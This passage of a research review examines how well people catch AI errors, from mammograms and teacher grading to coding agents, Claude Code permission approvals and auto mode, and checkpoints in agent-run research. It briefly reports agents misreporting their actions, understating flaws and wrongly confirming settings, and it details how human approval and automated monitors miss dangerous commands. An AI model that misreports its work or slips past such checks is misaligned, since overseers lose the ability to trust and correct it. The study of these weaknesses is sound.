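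If the maker then raises DocBot's accuracy to 98%, the hospital will get 59 plans wrong. The new procedure now beats the old one, but DocBot alone would get only 20 wrong.

A hospital can compare doctors who have DocBot with doctors who don't, as Worledge and colleagues did with their law students, to help it decide whether to adopt DocBot. But to decide whether doctors should keep reviewing DocBot's plans, it has to compare the reviewed plans with the ones DocBot originally wrote.

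Whether human review appears to reduce errors often depends on whether the joint decisions are compared with the experts' or the AI's. According to In-Mind, when an AI system is better than human experts at a task, joint decisions may be slightly more accurate than the experts' own but tend to be less accurate than the AI's. A company's claim that its reviewed AI outperforms people may therefore be true even if the AI would do better without the reviewers.

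Even when the error rate falls, the total number of errors can rise if AI increases the amount of work. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps applicants submit three times as many, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

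## Whether experts notice that AI advice is wrong

A doctor who reviews DocBot's plans can improve them only if she rejects wrong plans far more often than right ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people manage this. It pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

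On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, so it can be used to compare experiments with different scales.) But people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a research team that tried the same procedure on several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI,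 although the meta-analysis did not test that explanation. If the pattern holds for BetterTogether, whose doctors are less accurate than DocBot, the doctors and DocBot together would do worse than DocBot alone.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, as most reviewers do, humans and AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created text or images, the combination seemed to do better than either alone, but there were few such results and the gain could be due to chance. Explanations from the AI, confidence levels and the type of participant made no significant difference.

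Reviewers can lower the combined performance of human and AI by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice, and the pooled results don't show how much each contributed. To tell them apart, researchers have to know which advice is wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves.

### Following wrong advice

In an early experiment of this kind, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated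 82% correctly when the suggestion was right. They did much better than the least experienced when it was wrong, but still rated fewer than half (46%) correctly.

An AI can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a 2026 study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that people may take a missing prompt as a sign that there is nothing to find.

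Both studies tested people on scattered errors. Reviewers may also have to notice when a system that used to work has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a breakdown in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians) listened to recordings of heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests.

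Each participant heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI's advice was right for 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In that block, the on-screen picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something had failed.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given about 50%. The recordings had not become harder. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline.

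Answering before seeing the AI's advice brought no overall benefit, although in theory it should give doctors a judgment to compare with the AI's and make them less likely to listen only for sounds that confirm its advice. In the last block, participants who answered first ended up with 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice before answering. The answer-first group did better unaided than in their final answers, so they must have changed correct answers to the AI's wrong ones.

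Few participants realised that the AI was getting worse. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and 18 reported lower reliability when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Reviewers can evidently override individual outputs without concluding that the system has failed, since some of the other 30 must have disagreed with the AI on particular recordings. If all 30 had followed it throughout the last block, when it was always wrong, overall accuracy could not have exceeded 37.5%, but it was 58%.

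Following the advice was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor judges 80% of recordings correctly, believes the AI judges 96% correctly, and assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She should then expect the AI to be right in about 86% of their disagreements, so it makes sense for her to defer to it. But she should also expect only about two disagreements in ten recordings. In the last block she would have about eight. If the AI were 96% accurate, the chance of at least that many would be about one in 5,000. By then the number of disagreements is itself strong evidence that the AI has failed.

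Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves for those disagreements. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy held steady. The high accuracy figure at the start may have encouraged them to doubt their hearing before the software.

People do notice AI errors in some experiments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 82% of participants said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's results, and 93% did so if they had been warned that errors were possible. These participants had a different task and may not have been experts. They were also reporting whether they had seen any errors, which is easier than recognising that errors have become more common.

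Schlicker and colleagues list several limits of their experiment. It covered only one part of a diagnosis, and participants could not examine the patient or look at other test results. The AI's decline was fast and always followed the same course, whereas a real fault may be subtle or come and go. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of the useless advice in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Many participants were students or junior doctors, which is another reason for caution, although experience made no measurable difference to the results. The experiment also left out tiredness and time pressure, which would probably make detection harder.

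The experiment also measures under-reliance. In the first block the AI was right on nine recordings in ten, so a participant who simply copied it would have scored 90%. Participants averaged 81%, which means they rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct advice, depending on how many of them caught the single error. A few minutes later, when the AI was broken, the same people trusted it too much.

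### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

Language models give advice that is longer and more fluent than a one-word classification. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of such advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan, in a trial first reported as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

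Physicians given unaltered AI recommendations scored an average of 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those given altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' preferred diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76% with altered ones. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

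Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would have worsened diagnoses in the same way. The trial did not test this, because none of its physicians received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. It shows that flawed advice led to worse diagnoses than sound advice. To attribute the harm to automation bias, researchers would have to show that people are more likely to accept a mistake when they think a machine made it.

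An older experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), did make that comparison. It gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice written by human experts. Half the physicians believed the advice came from an AI, and the others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician received wrong advice in two cases.

Radiologists in one study rated advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. Wrong advice still made their diagnoses much less accurate, and labelling the advice as AI-generated did not significantly change this effect. A hospital therefore cannot assume that doctors who say they are sceptical of AI will catch its mistakes.

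Individual physicians differed widely. About 28% of the radiologists rejected the wrong advice in both cases, and about 28% reached the wrong diagnosis in both. Among the internal and emergency physicians, who read fewer X-rays, 17% rejected the advice both times and 42% were wrong both times. If rejecting the advice meant reaching the right diagnosis, radiologists caught about half of the errors and the other physicians about 38%. Some physicians would have misread the X-rays without any advice, so these figures do not measure how many mistakes the advice caused.

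The X-ray experiment supports the objection, at least for that task. But a finding of no significant difference doesn't rule out a small one, and a much larger experiment with teachers did find a small difference.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade for a student's exercise. The grade was always 5 out of 10, and it was always wrong. In one version the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and in the other the student had one right and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. A list beside the exercise marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so any teacher could work out the right grade by counting.

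When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague chose new grades that were off by about 1.4 points on average. Teachers who thought it came from an AI were off by about 1.6 points, or about 14% more. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as subject, county and experience, the researchers found a gap of 0.3 points, or 22%, which they report as their main result.

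The objection therefore explains most of what happened, since more than four-fifths of the remaining error would have occurred even if the advice had been attributed to a colleague. The AI label probably caused the rest, because the researchers assigned labels at random and kept the exercise the same.

Even where the objection is correct, it does not help a hospital that relies on review as a safeguard. If BetterTogether's doctors miss half of DocBot's errors, its patients are no better off for knowing that the doctors would have missed as many of a colleague's. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because a warning about machines will do little if people find it hard to set aside any answer they have already been given.

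### Why teachers let harsh grades stand

Labelling the grade as a colleague's or an AI's made no significant difference when the grade was too lenient. Teachers ended up about 1.9 points from the right grade if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.8 points if they thought an AI had. Both errors were larger than in the harsh case, so teachers were not good at correcting lenient grades under either label. The estimate is imprecise enough that the label's effect could be as large as it was for harsh grades, although a direct comparison of the two versions suggests that the effects differ.

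In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the difference: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teachers may have thought a strict AI was more expert than a generous one.

The paper supports this only in part. After grading, teachers rated the original grader, either an AI or a colleague, on qualities such as ability and responsibility. They rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the original grade was harsh or lenient. The difference was smaller when the grade was harsh, mainly because teachers thought worse of a harsh colleague than of a lenient one, while their opinion of the AI hardly changed. A harsh grade may therefore have reduced the colleague's credibility without increasing the AI's.

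Goulas and colleagues also calculated how much of the AI label's effect was due to each of these opinions. They attribute about 73% of the effect on harsh grades to perceived ability and about 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The researchers interpret the result as showing that the AI label raised perceived ability, which is hard to reconcile with teachers rating the AI as less able. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The evidence that teachers deferred more to harsh AI grades is stronger than the evidence for any of the explanations.

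The extra deference to the AI was largest among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who were confident with technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). For each of these groups, the researchers found no clear effect among the teachers outside it. They advise caution in comparing groups because some of the estimates overlap.

Monash Business School says younger, better-qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. But the estimates compare how each group treated the AI with how it treated a colleague. A group could therefore show a large difference because it corrected colleagues especially well, even if it corrected the AI as well as the other groups did.

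This experiment is unusual because the teachers had a list of correct and incorrect answers. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may be unable to see the mistake, but these teachers only had to count to five to check a grade. Those who left a harsh grade in place had either not checked it or not acted on what they found. In Allegheny County, hotline workers probably limited the damage from wrong risk scores because they had information of their own. The Greek teachers had all the information they needed, but many still stayed close to the grade they were shown.

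Some teachers may have had other reasons. In their comments, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home, and one asked how to grade a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. A teacher who gives 4 points for work worth 2 may be lenient on purpose, which the experiment would count as an error. But leniency cannot explain grades that were three points too low.

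### Learning from what happens to patients

Neither the teachers nor the heart-sound participants seem to have learned whether their answers were right. Doctors often find out, since patients recover or return. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* argues that such feedback could matter a great deal. It re-examines all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and finds that most gave participants no feedback on results. Those that did tended to report better performance by people and AI together, but the studies differed in many ways, so feedback may not be the reason.

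Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians could tell from patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. In their first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong because the drug worked equally well in both groups, where 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it.

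The physicians let the labels guide their treatment and generally failed to learn that both groups responded equally well. In a second experiment the drug did not work at all, and they did not notice that either. Their general attitudes towards AI did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug in the first experiment.

A wrong label from an AI can distort the evidence that would expose it. Suppose the AI wrongly labels 30 of 60 patients as highly sensitive to a drug, and a doctor gives the drug to 24 of them and to 15 of the other 30. She can expect about 18 recoveries in the first group and between 13 and 14 in the second. The patients labeled sensitive recover more often, but only because more of them received the drug. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare the two groups' treated patients with each other, and likewise their untreated patients.

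The researchers deliberately invented both the drug and the disease, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to draw on. The experiments therefore tested how physicians learn from results without testing their expertise. They also included no group without labels and no group that thought a person had assigned the labels, so some of the physicians' mistakes may have had little to do with AI. People often overestimate a treatment's effect when they give it frequently and many patients recover anyway, which could help explain why physicians believed in a drug that did nothing.

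Feedback may be less useful than it sounds if the AI's advice determines which outcomes doctors see. If DocBot wrongly sends a patient home, the patient may recover or go to another hospital, and either way BetterTogether's doctors will not learn of the error.

### Rejecting good advice

Experts also fail to use advice that would have helped them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

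The physicians could presumably have scored higher by copying the model's answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that some asked poor questions, while others held on to their first impression or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. The study did not test these explanations. Only the last two are clearly under-reliance, because a physician who asked GPT-4 poor questions may never have seen the right answer.

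*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports both problems in the same clinicians, who diagnosed children with the help of an AI. They were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40% when it did not. The drop suggests that wrong advice misled some of them, but they were also wrong in more than a third of the cases the AI got right. If reviewers made errors at these rates, the break-even condition implies that they would improve on the AI only if it was right less than about 52% of the time.

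The clinicians' confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right. The evidence is mixed, though, because physicians in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues felt less sure of their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. A hospital could use such doubt, where it exists, to identify cases that need a second look, even if the doctor does not change her answer.

Clinicians who both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice need to get better at telling the two apart. Just becoming more suspicious or more trusting would not give them that ability. In the meta-analysis, too, people contributed most where they were better at the task than the AI.

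### From experiments to ordinary practice

In all the experiments with planted errors, the AI advice was wrong far more often than a hospital should tolerate. It was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, for a quarter of the chest X-rays, and for half the cases given to one group of physicians in Pakistan. Sánchez notes that AI systems in clinical use make errors much less often than the simulated mammography system did.

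How often the AI is wrong affects how many patients come to harm. When its suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating about 55% of the time. With suggestions that were wrong 30% of the time, that would leave about 164 errors in every 1,000 mammograms. If the AI was wrong only 2% of the time and the radiologists missed the same share of its mistakes, about 11 would remain.

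Experts might miss a larger share of an AI's errors when those errors are rare, as inspectors do when targets are rare. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes. In experiments, frequent errors gave participants plenty of reason for suspicion, yet many still missed them. Laboratory studies may therefore overestimate both how many errors reach patients and how likely reviewers are to catch any particular error.

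How often experts notice wrong advice also depends on which errors a study uses. In the X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially damaging when it concerned parts of the image that doctors often overlook anyway. Reviewers will therefore seem more alert in a study that uses obvious mistakes than in one that uses well-known blind spots. Either result applies to a particular AI system only if that system makes the same kind of mistakes.

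Participants' answers in these studies did not affect real patients. The Greek teachers reviewed a single grade in a survey that took about seven minutes, and completing it earned a charity €0.50. A doctor in a clinic has far more reason to take care, and can ask the patient another question, order a test or consult a colleague, but may also be tired and have a full waiting room.

Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received help from a language model. The researchers could not reliably tell these physicians' clinical notes from those of physicians without such help, and saw no sign in the notes that physicians had simply adopted the model's assessments. That is reassuring, but the researchers had not planted any errors, so the comparison cannot show how many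 of the model's actual errors the physicians caught. The notes would also look alike if the model had mostly recommended what physicians would have done anyway.

A study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, comes closer to measuring how often clinicians catch errors in practice. Machines that record ECGs often print a diagnosis as well. According to *Black Box Warning*, when the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted its reading a quarter of the time. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to treat their heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

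Clinicians therefore seem to have rejected about three in four wrong readings, better than the experts did in most of the experiments. This may be because a doctor can compare the printed diagnosis with the trace beside it. Sánchez proposes that AI helps clinicians most when it points to something they can check quickly, such as a marked area on a scan. Checking a diagnosis that comes with several paragraphs of argument from a language model takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. No trial has tested this idea directly, but it would explain why AI improved breast screening in Sweden and helped physicians with GPT-4 so little.

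## Whether people can check long answers, code and the work of AI agents

A radiologist who doubts an AI's diagnosis can look at the scan again and make her own. But people who review a ten-page report or new software written by an AI usually have no answer of their own to compare it with, because they gave the AI the job to avoid doing it themselves.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how review has become harder as AI has changed. Older systems produced a single prediction or score, and the reviewer had to decide whether it was right. Language models write long texts and programs, for which there may be many acceptable answers. AI agents pursue a goal over many steps, choosing which files to open and which commands to run. Their users have to judge the steps as well as the result, because an agent can delete a file or publish private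 data and still produce a good result.

Suppose BetterTogether asks an agent to write a program that calculates drug doses. The agent makes 50 changes to the code, and each is 99% likely to be correct. If the mistakes are unrelated, about four in ten such programs will contain at least one mistake. But the hospital's programmer will read about 99 correct changes for every wrong one. To be sure of finding every mistake, she may have to work out the right dose for every kind of patient, which is much of the work of writing the program.

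Mistakes may also be hard to see because the work looks finished. Faulty code often runs without an error message, and an invented reference has an author and a year, just as a real one does. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents can also misreport what they did, such as what a tool returned. A busy reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may therefore be checking the least reliable part of its output.

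### What people could add, and what AI assistance takes away

People could still improve on an AI's judgment if they made different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Many of the questions resemble tasks in overseeing advanced AI, such as deciding whether a chatbot has lied or whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Others test factual knowledge, reasoning or judgments about bias. The researchers recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and used the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

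People working alone got 62.5% of the questions right, and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Shi and colleagues call this share the opportunity, because choosing the human answer would correct the AI's error. Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5%, a share the researchers call the risk because choosing the human answer would introduce an error.

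As in the break-even condition, review helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Here the risk was larger than the opportunity, so always preferring the human answer would have made the results slightly worse. Someone who always knew which source to believe would have got 78.0% right. Perfect choices always improve on the better of the two sources by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

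This supports defenders of human review, who argue that people and machines make different mistakes. A second AI would have been less useful than people, because the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other than with people's errors. Even if someone had always picked the correct answer whenever there was one, combining the two models would have produced fewer correct answers than combining either model with people.

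How much people could correct depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions, and a more accurate AI would have left them less to correct. The researchers looked for tasks on which an AI model scored below 70%, and they most often rejected a dataset because AI already did too well on it.

Shi and colleagues then compared unaided people with people who had help from an AI. In one arrangement, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid which one Sonnet preferred, so that people would be less inclined to defer to it. Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. For every 1,000 questions, these percentages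 give:

| | People alone | People shown Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 127 | 71 |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 155 | 107 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |

The suggestions made people agree with Sonnet more often, whether or not it was right. Even if someone always picked the correct answer when either the person or Sonnet had given it, only about 72% of answers would now be correct. Reviewers' average accuracy barely changed, so an organisation that looked only at that figure would miss the loss of more than two-fifths of the corrections they could have offered.

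In the other arrangement, Gemini divided each question into smaller parts and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

Both kinds of help also made people worse at recognising unsafe plans. People identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's method. They became better at recognising safe plans, but that helps little if the reviewer's job is to stop unsafe ones.

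These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, only 11 people judged the agents' plans unaided, compared with 43 who used Gemini's method. On two of the datasets, the models could also search the web when tested alone but not when helping people, so some of the help was probably poor. Still, the same pattern appeared with both methods and both models. Similarly, the British breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers an AI had missed once they could see its prompts.

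Shi and colleagues also tested software that chose between the human and AI answers, mainly by comparing how confident each was. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of assistance. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the software's choices were on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better of the two sources. People often know something the AI does not, but neither they nor the software could reliably identify those cases.

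### How programmers miss a hidden defect

A reviewer can fail at any of several steps in checking code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short coding tasks each and a coding agent to help. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible failure, meaning that it failed an automatic check and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

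One task was to calculate what a customer owed. The agent's code counted approved charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might miss the error, and so might a sensible test with a cancelled charge.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in every case:

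| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Participant added only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

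Most of these failures happened because participants did not look for anything in particular. Some asked the agent to check its own work, which left the same system to decide what might be wrong. Laziness explains few of the failures, since participants went beyond the automatic check in 65 of the 71 cases. When they had evidence of the defect in front of them, they recognised it 30 times out of 35.

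Participants rarely knew they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager would therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they were sure. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. The difference also gives an idea of how much extra time careful review takes, even for a single short function.

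After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. In the second round, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Some also suspected a trap by then, which a programmer at work would have less reason to do.

A visible failure may have made people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the result is only suggestive.

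The overall success rate of 39% is weak evidence about programmers in general because success depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest task. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant reported not feeling the need to put in much effort. A real project would have higher stakes but far more code to read.

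### How often users approve an agent's requests

Many agents ask permission before they do something that could cause damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving.

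A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are inattentive. If 99 in 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of all requests, and a reviewer who approves 97% must be rejecting some safe ones. Testing whether reviewers notice dangerous requests requires showing them some.

Anthropic tested whether people would stop a dangerous command by having 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually have run. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, including about 17% of those that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

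These testers would also have added little to the automated check, which let 116 dangerous commands through. People stopped six of those, or about 5%. In Shi and colleagues' terms, the opportunity was six in 1,053. People might do better if they saw only a few difficult requests instead of every routine one.

These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing users' approvals with the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the command ran. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check stopped safe commands in the experiment (their false override rates). In earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

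Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users choose their own mode, which may depend on the task, and because another AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

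Many users already did not review each action. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off, and about half of active users of the command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without a permission request. For these users, auto mode could be an improvement even if it is worse than a careful person at reviewing actions. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps for individuals and small teams.

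Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Users may have rejected some plans only because they preferred another approach, so the higher rate does not show that people are good at finding errors in plans. But a plan describes the whole task in terms that users can compare with what they wanted, which is much harder to do with a single command partway through.

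### A few human checkpoints in a long process

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, report much more encouraging results from an arrangement in which a person makes only three decisions. AI agents carried out social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper, using four large datasets on health and population. In 100 runs, the agents worked without human involvement and wrote their own code to analyse the data. In another 100 runs with the same underlying AI model, prepared code handled the data and statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method and publication. The fully automated runs ended in a critical failure 72% of the time, compared with 16% for those with prepared code and human checkpoints.

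The lower figure depends on Zhu and colleagues counting a run as a success if the researcher refused to publish a flawed study. In one such run, the AI tried to measure whether a Chinese health insurance scheme for rural residents had reduced inflammation, using city dwellers for comparison. This method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme, but a statistical test showed that they were already diverging before it began. The AI's early drafts understated the problem, and the researcher declined to approve the paper.

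The rule is reasonable if the purpose is to keep false claims out of print. A hospital would also count it as a success if a doctor stopped a dangerous plan from DocBot. But a researcher who rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero, because the rate doesn't count any sound studies the researcher stopped. The comparison also favours the runs with checkpoints, because nobody could stop a study in the fully automated runs, so every flawed one counted as a failure.

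Three experts also rated each run on separate criteria, and these ratings give a fuller picture:

| Share of runs | Checkpoints and prepared code | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The method could support a causal claim | 65% | 31% |
| The text matched the results and sources | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

At least 35 of the 100 runs with checkpoints therefore had a serious flaw, which is more than twice the failure rate. The number could be considerably higher if the flaws on different criteria mostly affected different runs. These runs still did far better on every criterion, so the rule about refusals cannot explain the whole improvement. The experts were not supposed to know which arrangement had produced a study, but they could have guessed it when the record ended with a person's refusal.

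The improvement also came from two changes at once, prepared code and human checkpoints. To separate their effects, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies, 20 for each combination. With neither, 70% failed. Checkpoints alone reduced this to 45%, prepared code alone to 35%, and the two together to 20%. The people seem to have helped, but adding checkpoints to the prepared code meant only three fewer failures in 20 runs, which could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues presumably also counted refusals as successes in these runs. The prepared code improved reliability at least as much as the checkpoints did, partly by removing work that someone would otherwise have had to check.

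Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the researcher spent at each checkpoint or what they looked at. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail of this kind. A single scientist directed a team of AI agents through three experiments with an X-ray instrument, and the researchers kept every message. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but accounted for 18% of the corrections in two of the experiments and 8% in the other, not counting errors caught by whoever made them.

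In one case, the scientist had told the agents to allow measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, and another agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. A reviewer who had read only the settings or the agent's report would have found nothing wrong. The scientist could see the mistake at once because the plot showed what the instrument had done.

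Luthra and colleagues studied only one scientist and relied mainly on AI models to classify the messages. Their records also omit any errors that nobody caught, so they do not give a catch rate. The records do show that an expert can find faults in an agent's work without reading most of it, if some part of the result is easy for her to judge.

### Whether working with agents erodes the skill to check them

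If review depends on expertise, it matters whether people keep that expertise once agents do most of the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, which leaves them less prepared to take over when a machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

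Some researchers blame both automation itself and the way developers design agents for making agents' work hard to check. Developers mostly judge agents by their speed, their accuracy and how much work they complete. The agents produce a rapid stream of plans, commands and messages in a form that is hard to follow, and users have to supervise it while trying to do their own work. Users start to approve things they only partly understand. Because they no longer do the delegated work themselves, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to understand it, and beginners may never acquire that knowledge.

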